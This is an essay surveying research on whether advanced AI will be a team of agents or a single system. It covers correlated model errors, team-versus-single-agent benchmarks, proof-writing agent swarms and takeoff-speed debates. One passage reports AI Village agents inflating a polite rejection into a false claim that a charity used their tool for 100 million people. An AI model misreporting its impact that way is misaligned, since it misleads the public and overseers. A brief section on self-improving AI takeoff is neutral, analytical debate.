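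Their model is science, where researchers divide the cognitive labour by pursuing different approaches to a problem. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and Watson and Crick, who had different theoretical tools, used them to work out the double helix. Diversity also keeps unpopular ideas alive. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers, and most researchers settled on excess acid. A few dissenters kept pursuing the bacterial explanation, and in 1984 Marshall and Warren published decisive evidence for it. A community can also contain both cautious people who keep its results reliable and bold people who take risks on unlikely ideas, and it is hard for one person to do both.

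Singer and Garzino Demo also cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's mathematical result that a diverse group can be expected to outperform a group of experts on sufficiently difficult problems, because when one member's method stalls, another's may make progress. This advantage depends on the members getting stuck in different places.

They are not entirely consistent about what counts as different. They dismiss asking one model to play devil's advocate, but they accept a team in which one copy of a model is told to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. Their case is much stronger for models with different training data or designs.

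They also agree with critics that a single model like today's cannot replicate the full range of human discovery. But Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in one shot. This is only one theorem, but it weakens the argument that breakthroughs require a team of agents.

### How much is a second opinion worth?

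A majority vote shows why differences matter. Suppose three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time, and with nine such judges it would be right 98 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, states the general result that if voters are independent and better than chance, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

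Three copies that always give the same answer are still right only 80 per cent of the time, so their unanimity adds no accuracy. Real judges fall between this case and full independence. If the three always agree with each other on 40 per cent of questions and are independent on the rest, the majority is right 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 89.6 = 85.8 per cent of the time.

Studies of language models suggest that buying from several suppliers provides little independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to make judgments such as whether one sentence follows from another. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar vote among fifteen models on legal questions.

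| Test | Models voting | Majority right | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison is a little unfair to the majority, because nobody knows which model is best without an answer key. A buyer without one may still be safer with a panel than with a model picked at random. But the panels did far worse than independent judges would have. Kohli calculated that, on the first set of sentence pairs, nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

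Kohli also converts the overlap into effective votes. If n judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. With n = 9 and r = 0.391, that is 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/r, or about 2.6. Panels of people were roughly twice as independent, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. That range probably overstates their independence, because Kohli drew the human votes at random from a pool of labels, which hides any blind spots that two annotators share.

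The overlap appears in more than one task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for the diversity argument, because it suggests that models become more alike as they improve.

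Using models from different suppliers helps somewhat. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs to 8.9 per cent for different-family pairs, and it rose slightly under another method of reading the activity.

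A buyer choosing a second model may do better with a more accurate one than with one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's. If two judges each err with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors, both err with probability p² + r·p(1 − p). When each judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time and r is 0.36, both are wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers that rate to about 8 per cent. Keeping r at 0.36 but using judges who are each wrong 15 per cent of the time lowers it to about 7 per cent.

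Diversity can still be useful. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that combining them rarely beat the best single model. But when quality was equal, a varied group beat repeated answers from one model. Today's suppliers do not offer much variety, though. Singer and Garzino Demo want models with deeply different designs, so a panel of well-known commercial models is a poor test of their proposal.

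Voting is also a poor test of a group's ability to make discoveries, because one member's success can be enough. In the Colombian law test, at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. If there had been an easy way to check each answer, the group would have easily beaten its best member. Mathematicians often have such a way, because a computer can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it. Groups of different models therefore look most promising for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

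### Do machines need a society?

Human intelligence may have grown through groups only because brains leave people few alternatives. Brains cannot grow much larger, they die, and people can pass on what they have learned only slowly, by talking, writing or demonstrating. A developer, by contrast, can enlarge a model, run it faster, and copy everything it has learned onto another computer. Singer and Garzino Demo themselves acknowledge the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more parameters, data and computing power. And although it took a whole society to write the human record used as training data, a single model can now learn from a great deal of it.

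Singer and Garzino Demo reply that the benefits of diversity come from the structure of hard problems, not from anything specifically human. Hard problems have many approaches that look promising but lead nowhere, and these can't be reliably identified in advance. A model with one design and one training history will tend to try the same wrong approaches every time. They add that AI teams avoid much of the personal friction that makes diverse human groups hard to run.

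This reply answers the point about copying well, because a thousand copies of one model all have the same blind spots. It is weaker against the point about enlargement, since a larger model may have fewer blind spots, and in the calculation of shared errors, better judges helped more than more varied ones. The reply also supports only a variety of reasoners, all of which could belong to one company.

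The social argument may best support the human part of the distributed picture. If the best models increasingly make the same mistakes, a person may be the most independent judge available. An adjuster at the imaginary insurer who once owned a phone with the wrong date could still question a high fraud score. Kohli notes that whether panels of people and models would be more independent is an open question. An adjuster who merely approves what is on the screen adds no independent judgment.

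## Do teams of AI agents outperform a single agent?

Voting helps little when models make the same mistakes, but a team can also divide up a job. Teams produced some of the most striking AI results of 2026. When researchers give a single agent the same budget as a team, though, the team often does no better and sometimes does much worse.

### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Anthropic, which published the proof in September, the agents used about six billion output tokens and wrote 13 million lines.

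Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded on Prove2Me, a Columbia University platform that DAPLab (2026) describes as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones, and other agents could look up which of those were ready to prove.

The researcher Tianyi Peng sent occasional instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and they caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, one agent noticed that a lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one) would take far longer than the few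 days another agent had estimated, because it depended on a theorem that the project had rated at months of work.

The November run, with its lead agent and 999 helpers, used an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. Martin reports that it took 28.7 hours and a third as many output tokens, and that the proof was one-seventh as long. The agents no longer had Prove2Me or a researcher's instructions, but they did have other help:

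- 60 statements to prove, made up of the final theorem and 59 milestones
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the proof
- the definitions that the statements use
- 47 lemmas that the earlier run had already proved
- 19 automatic messages telling the lead agent how much time remained

Because the model, the tools and the starting point all changed, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from having more agents.

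The clearest benefit of a team this large is speed. A third of six billion tokens is two billion, or two million per agent. At the same average pace, a single agent would need 28,700 hours, or more than three years, to write all two billion. It would probably need fewer tokens, since it would have nobody to coordinate with, but even a tenth as many would take four months.

Formal proof suits a team of agents unusually well. Each lemma has an exact statement, so an agent can use it without knowing how another agent proved it, and Lean rejects any proof with a gap. But when 100 agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

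Other large projects have similar advantages. The 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler for Anthropic took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and a compiler is easy to test by compiling programs with it. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 of its agents had solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics in 88 hours. Mathematicians outside the company had not yet reviewed the paper, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). These projects are good evidence of what teams can do, but finding out whether a team is better than a single agent requires giving both the same job.

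### When every user has a separate agent

The agents in the Fermat runs all had the same goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people and have to share something. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated environments, where researchers share a computing budget, programmers share a queue for merging code before a release, patients need urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups of people order food or book a trip together.

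Each scenario has two versions. In one, a single agent, the coordinator, serves every user. In the other, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. The coordinator did better than the team of agents in all four environments. The table gives the results for two Claude models in three of those environments, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Environment | Model | Separate agents | One coordinator | Separate agents with the best fix |
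|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 30% | 64% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Merge queue | Opus 5 | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Merge queue | Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% | 97% |
| Clinic | Opus 5 | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3% |
| Clinic | Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 74.2% | 91.8% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

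The reasons differed. With the computing budget, agents were less likely to act in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent with 4 users to 10 per cent with 16. No agent was responsible for deciding whose jobs mattered most. Adding a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank the work by value helped at every team size, but it did not beat the coordinator in the largest teams.

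A lead made almost no difference to the group orders, where the problem was timing. In at least 94 per cent of the episodes that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But that agent had the message in view at checkout in only 47 to 67 per cent of these episodes. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed episodes, blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were rerun without it.

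At the clinic, many agents gave an urgent patient a later appointment or a place on a waiting list when they should have moved a routine patient's appointment. More communication did not help. Opus 5 agents scored 81.0 per cent when they could read shared patient notes but not message each other, and 69.5 per cent when they could also send messages. Telling the agents not to put off urgent patients, to act on what they heard from other callers and to book before ending the call raised the team's score well above the coordinator's. However, this compares the team with the original coordinator, which better instructions might also have improved.

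Besides being a single agent, a coordinator has the advantages of seeing every request and being able to act for everybody. The experiment therefore measures the performance lost by dividing information and authority as much as the performance lost by having many agents. That is useful for understanding systems with many owners, because information and authority are usually divided among them.

Paliskara and colleagues are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running all 74 once with a team of Opus 5 agents requires processing about 3.4 billion tokens, so most researchers probably won't run the benchmark often.

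### Comparisons at equal budgets

Teams usually use more computing power than single agents, and a single agent also tends to improve when given more time to think. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computing. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and limited a team's combined working steps to the same maximum as a single agent's.

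The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator scored 63 per cent and a single agent scored 35. In PlanCraft, a test of planning in Minecraft, a single agent scored 57 per cent, while the teams scored between 17 and 35. The differences were much smaller on office tasks and software repairs.

There is a possible explanation in the agents' logs. A single financial analyst agent searched one source after another without getting very deep into any of them, whereas a team could look into several at once. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the wall. The teams had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although only the third agent was necessary. Because the budget was fixed, the messages between them used up steps that a single agent could have used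 for the task.

The teams in Kim and colleagues' study failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. The paper also reports that teams amplified errors 17.2 times when their members worked separately and 4.4 times when they had an orchestrator, but these figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures.

They also offer a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds on fewer than about 45 per cent of tasks, and hurt when it succeeds on more. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the effect behind this rule is no longer statistically significant under a stricter correction. They tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with a model playing the customer. Their team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that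 used the database and an adviser on company policy. They capped the team's output tokens at a level based on what a single agent normally used.

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. It did worse even in the two cases where the rule predicted it would do better, by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

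But this team was badly designed. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the tools it was planning to use, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi disclose the fault and built a fix, but did not rerun the full experiment with it. The result is better evidence that poor handoffs hurt a team's performance than that every customer service team would do worse than a single agent.

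*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts, giving each team as many thinking tokens (those spent on reasoning before answering) as the single agent. The single agent scored highest, or statistically tied for highest, at every budget except the smallest. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39 per cent, while a team that debated its answers averaged 38 per cent. The debating team scored much higher than the single agent at the smallest budget, 100 tokens, but that is too few for either to reason usefully.

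These studies mostly used older or smaller models, but *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the evaluation company Vals AI, tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building 50 web applications, with and without a team. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons.

| Model and effort | Agents | Score | Cost per app | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | Single | 77.6% | $1.22 | 12 min |
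| GPT 6 Sol, medium | Team | 84.9% | $3.07 | 12 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | Single | 89.0% | $4.82 | 38 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | Team | 90.4% | $8.54 | 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Single | 91.5% | $4.08 | 20 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | Team | 91.2% | $9.10 | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Single | 89.8% | $23.77 | 75 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Team | 93.2% | $122 | 174 min |

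Only the gain for Sol at medium effort, 7.3 points, was statistically significant. Raising the effort level or switching models also produced better apps than a single Sol agent at medium effort. Sol at maximum effort scored higher than the medium-effort team for $1.75 more. A single Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort scored higher than every version of Sol, for less than half the price of Sol's most expensive team.

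Most of a team's additional cost came from reading, since every agent had to reread its own copy of the specification and its own working notes. Teams didn't always save time, because Opus's lead agent tended to send out builders and testers in successive waves. The budgets in this test were not equal, and each arrangement ran only once. Still, the results are consistent with other findings, including Anthropic's that a swarm found about as many software flaws as separate agents when token use was equal.

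### Why handoffs matter

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. Suppose one agent reads a contract and sends a summary to another. If the summary leaves out a clause, the second agent can't recover it from the summary. In general, let C be everything the single agent has in view, M the messages that a team produces from C, and Y the correct answer. Then

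I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from.

The theorem describes an ideal agent that makes perfect use of all the information it has. Real models overlook things in long or cluttered documents, so a team that filters the material first may do better. The inequality also doesn't cover a team whose members read different documents, because their messages can contain information that the single agent never saw. That is probably part of why teams did so well at financial analysis.

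Errors also build up along a chain. If a job passes through ten agents, each of which does its step and hands it on correctly 98 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, the chance of success is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

With fifty agents it is 36 per cent. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody repairs them.

A single agent that takes ten steps, each 98 per cent reliable, will also succeed 82 per cent of the time, so this calculation alone is no argument against teams. But a team can also fail at the handoffs between steps. If each of the ten steps and nine handoffs works 98 per cent of the time, the team's chance of success falls to 0.98¹⁹, or 68 per cent.

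Good checks can more than make up for this. If a check catches nine out of ten failures and an agent then fixes them, each step's reliability rises from 98 to 99.8 per cent, and ten steps all succeed 98 per cent of the time. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified all 29,511 theorems used in the first Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If each theorem had been 98 per cent likely to be correct and none had been checked, the proof would have had essentially no chance of being correct.

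A parallel search, by contrast, is more likely to succeed as agents are added, because only one of them has to find a solution. If ten agents each have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a solution that is easy to verify, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. One agent making ten independent attempts one after another would have the same chance but take ten times as long.

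Even a single agent has handoffs, because on a long job it runs out of room for its notes and has to continue from its own summary. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes an error that grew in the AI Village, an experiment in which 27 agents share goals and a group chat. The agents had built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent them a polite, probably automated rejection. They recorded this as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. The Village has no control group, so we don't know whether one agent working from its own summaries would have made the same mistake.

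### A theoretical argument for teams

In measurements so far, teams have a fairly narrow advantage. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) make a far bigger claim in *Position*. They use mathematical proofs to argue that systems of many agents are a foreseeable path to AGI and that enlarging a single model is not enough.

Liao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that has to use one setting for tasks with different best settings will always perform worse overall than specialists. For example, suppose a model has a single setting for the length of its answers, and legal work goes best at 10 and casual chat at 2. If both tasks count equally, training will leave the setting at about 6, which suits neither.

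However, a large model doesn't have to use one setting for every task. It can adjust the setting to suit each request, such as a legal question. A model with enough parameters may be able to do this for a great many tasks, in which case the loss could be very small.

Another proof is about how much data a model needs. Liao and colleagues assume that each of K tasks involves only a few relevant variables, at most d, while all possible inputs together have a much larger number, D. With N training examples and constants left out, they estimate the errors as

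single model: N^(−1/D)

specialists with a router: K × N^(−1/d).

With a million examples, ten tasks, D = 12 and d = 3, the single model's error is about 0.32 and the specialists' error is about 0.10. The gap widens quickly as N grows.

Nearly all of this advantage comes from assuming that the single model must learn the whole twelve-dimensional space, including the parts where no real task occurs, while each specialist has to learn only its own three dimensions. If the single model can learn which variables matter for each task, its error shrinks at the same rate as the specialists' error. Liao and colleagues themselves give a formula for transformers, the design behind today's language models, in which the error depends on the number of dimensions in the task rather than in the whole space.

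They also assume that someone has divided the tasks perfectly and that the router sends each request to the right specialist with negligible error. Several of the experiments went wrong at these steps. The Minecraft teams divided a task that was better left whole, and the database agent in the customer service test did not carry out the orchestrator's orders as written.

Even if every assumption holds, the proofs apply to specialists with different parameters. The 1,000 agents in the November run all used the same model, so the proofs can't explain their success. Liao and colleagues do give a reason to expect specialists to outperform a small model that has to handle conflicting tasks alone, but that is a much weaker claim than that the path to AGI requires a team.

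### Copies of one model under one owner

A team of agents is most likely to be worth its cost when the job divides into pieces that agents can work on separately, each piece is easy to check, and finishing sooner is worth extra money. Formal proof meets all three conditions, and research that draws on many sources often meets enough of them. When each step depends closely on the one before, a single agent is usually better, and the money for a team may be better spent on a stronger model or more time to think.

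The most successful teams only weakly support the view that advanced AI will be a distributed system, because each team had a single owner. They don't support the patchwork AGI hypothesis, since a copy of a frontier model is hardly a narrow specialist. If anything, such runs favour whoever has the most computing power, because a company that can afford 10,000 agents can finish in days what might take a smaller rival years.

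*Worse Together* studies a setup closer to a federated human-machine system, because each agent answers to a different person, and its teams performed worse. This gives organisations a reason to centralise. For example, a clinic that noticed the difference might stop dealing with patients' own agents and make everyone use its scheduler.

Centralising is harder when people's interests conflict. The woman with the burst pipe wants £4,000, and her insurer may want to pay less. A coordinator serving both would have to decide how much weight to give each one's interests, and neither has much reason to trust it with that decision. They might sensibly prefer separate agents, even if the claim takes longer to settle.

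Separate agents also did much better when Paliskara and colleagues gave them clear procedures or made them read their messages before placing an order. Rules like these could let different owners cooperate without handing everything to one coordinator. But a clinic would have to persuade the makers of its patients' agents to adopt the rules, which the researchers could impose on every agent in their simulation.

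## Has AI progress been gradual, or has it come in jumps?

Clinics, companies and software makers need time to agree on rules for their agents, and how much they get depends on how fast AI improves. The pace alone doesn't settle whether AI will be distributed, but people on both sides cite it in their arguments, and there is a lot of data on it.

### How to measure a jump

A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long-running study by a small research group, searched the history of technology for such jumps. The group measures them in "number of years worth of progress at past rates", in words that Discover magazine quotes. As a formula:

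years ahead = (observed value − trend value) / yearly rate

If a record usually rises by 2 points a year and the trend predicts 50 for this year, a product that scores 70 is ten years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. Progress is gradual if new results stay close to the trend.

The answer depends heavily on which trend one extends. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT over roughly a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500 times. If the earlier progress was linear, explosives gained 0.0015 times the power of TNT each year, and nuclear weapons came 3 million years ahead of the trend. If it was exponential, power doubled every 500 years, and going from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about eleven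 doublings, or some 5,600 years. AI Impacts' own figure, according to Discover, was about 6,000 years, so the group evidently assumed steady doubling.

A jump is also different from an acceleration. After a jump, progress can continue at the old rate from a higher level. In an acceleration, the rate itself increases, so the distance from the old trend keeps growing. If the rate becomes k times as high, then after t years the technology is (k − 1) × t years ahead of the old trend. Even without a jump, a technology whose rate of progress doubles is one year ahead after one year and ten years ahead after ten.

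### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging its speed by world economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current economic growth. World output grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker systems would be worth a lot of money before anyone built much stronger ones. In a fast takeoff, the economy would look fairly ordinary until shortly before it changed completely.

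Nobody can apply this definition until takeoff is well under way. It also combines what AI can do with how widely people use it, since an AI system that nobody uses outside the laboratory adds nothing to world output.

Much of the argument goes back to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued that a single project with a few key insights could produce an AI that improved its own design and went very quickly from modest to overwhelming ability. He pointed to evolution, noting that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees' and fairly similar in design, yet chimpanzees have no science or cities. Hanson replied that useful ability comes mostly from a large stock of separate skills and inventions, which no single project could produce faster than the rest of the world. He noted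 that farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously without any one village or factory taking over.

Hanson expected fast change and thought the economy might one day double within months or even weeks. They disagreed mainly about whether the growth would happen in one place, which it could do even if progress were gradual.

Events since then don't fit either of their views neatly. The leading models have come from large companies with enormous computing budgets, and competitors have often caught up within months, much as Hanson would have expected. But one general method, training on huge amounts of text, has produced a range of abilities that his account suggested would come from many separate inventions.

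### Jumps in older technologies

By 2020 AI Impacts had examined 38 technological trends and found ten events clearly more than a century ahead of the trend, along with 53 smaller or less certain jumps. On average, large jumps produced about 14 per cent of the progress in a trend. That figure is probably too high for technology in general, because the group chose many of the trends after someone suggested they contained a jump.

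Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic until 1919. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, only six years ahead of the fastest liners, but the first aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes got faster every few years, but they didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Alcock and Brown then crossed roughly four times as fast as the fastest liner.

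Grace thinks an observer could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when the first intercontinental missile cut the time needed to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rockets had been improving faster than aeroplanes, and a missile has to go extremely fast to fly that far at all. The observer would have needed to track rockets, because the jump could not be predicted from the record for crossing the Atlantic.

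The apparent size of a jump depends on which past trend is extended. For example, the ship SS Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of trend if sizes had been growing steadily. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it approaches infinity at a particular date, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

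Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further rapid progress.

The survey included only two trends in AI, and neither had a substantial jump. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 program that convinced many researchers that neural networks could recognise images, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, which suggests that an innovation can matter a great deal without producing a substantial jump.

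### What the indices show

The broadest measure of recent progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from the results of many benchmarks. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, the ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets GPT-5 to 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130, so a score is only meaningful when compared with another model's. Old scores can also move by a few points when Epoch adds new models and tests.

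The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. The best score among earlier kinds of model had risen by about 6 points a year. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, against a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that five-point gain is a little over four months of progress.

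However, that is the gap between two models, and the size of a discontinuity depends on where the trend stood on the release date, 9 November. Epoch's line, extended to that date, gives about 167.9, so GPT-6 Astra was already slightly above it. The table compares Fable 5.2 with the previous record and with both of Epoch's trends.

| Comparison | Value on 9 November 2026 | Lead in points | Points a year | Time ahead |
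|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 169 | 5 | 14 | 4 months |
| Trend since September 2024 | 167.9 | 6.1 | 14 | 5 months |
| Trend of earlier, non-reasoning models | 146.4 | 27.6 | 6.4 | 4.3 years |

Fable 5.2's score is five months ahead of one trend and more than four years ahead of another. The five-month figure is the better guide to whether Fable 5.2 was a jump, because the slope changed two years earlier.

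Fable 5.2 scored within about a tenth of a point of the top of the 90 per cent confidence range given by Epoch's method, which was about 173.9. That difference is too small to mean much. Epoch fitted the line to records up to June using scores from September, and later revisions can easily shift a score by more than a tenth of a point. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, while Epoch's September table has 129 and 147.

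AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is also too high for a field that moves this fast. Ten years of progress at 14 points a year would be 140 points, more than the gap between Fable 5.2 and StableLM, a weak model from 2023 that scores 54. Half a year's progress arriving at once could be serious even though it would not count as a moderate jump.

Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in 2024 on more than one measure. The best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April, and the length of task that models can complete began growing 40 per cent faster in October. But one of the four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 report showed no acceleration. That measure was based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent training at that kind of work.

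### Longer tasks and better predictions

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and estimates how long a task can be before agents stop completing it reliably. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that this length at first doubled about every seven months, and more recently every three to four. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that doubling every seven months multiplies task length by about 3.3 in a year, and doubling every three and a half months multiplies it by about 10.

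In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Smooth progress on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence about progress on other tasks.

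The most abrupt change is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures and argued that most AI methods only make use of the intelligence that comes from learning to predict.

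*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on the company's own code. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step. It fell by about 2 per cent a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 14 per cent a year after that. The log of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year in the first period and 0.156 a year in the second, about seven times as fast. Nine months at the new rate would put OpenAI about 4.6 years ahead of the old trend ((7.1 − 1) × 0.75).

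The earlier trend may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent jump look more dramatic. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years. In this view, the company solved the problem in early 2026 and then applied two years of ordinary research almost at once, using a lot of idle computing power. gw does not claim to know this, but treats it as the default explanation. If it is right, progress should slow again once OpenAI has caught up.

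Epoch's index also doesn't match the loss. Its record-setting models from February to June 2026 all lie within two points of its straight line, even though loss was falling so fast in those months. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a tentative explanation from METR. Models may differ in how well they use extra output, so a model that predicts the next word better doesn't necessarily gain as much from writing out a long chain of reasoning.

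Capability has also improved without a matching improvement in pretraining loss. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, according to Lorica, but o3 was far more capable, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out this stage of training. The break in OpenAI's curve is good evidence that one ingredient of AI improved abruptly at one company, but much weaker evidence of a jump in what AI can do.

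### How a smooth average can hide a jump

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire suddenly. This worried some researchers, because a developer might build a dangerous ability without any warning. The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten parts and earns a point only if all ten are right. If the model gets each part right with probability p, it earns the point with probability p¹⁰:

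| Each part right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

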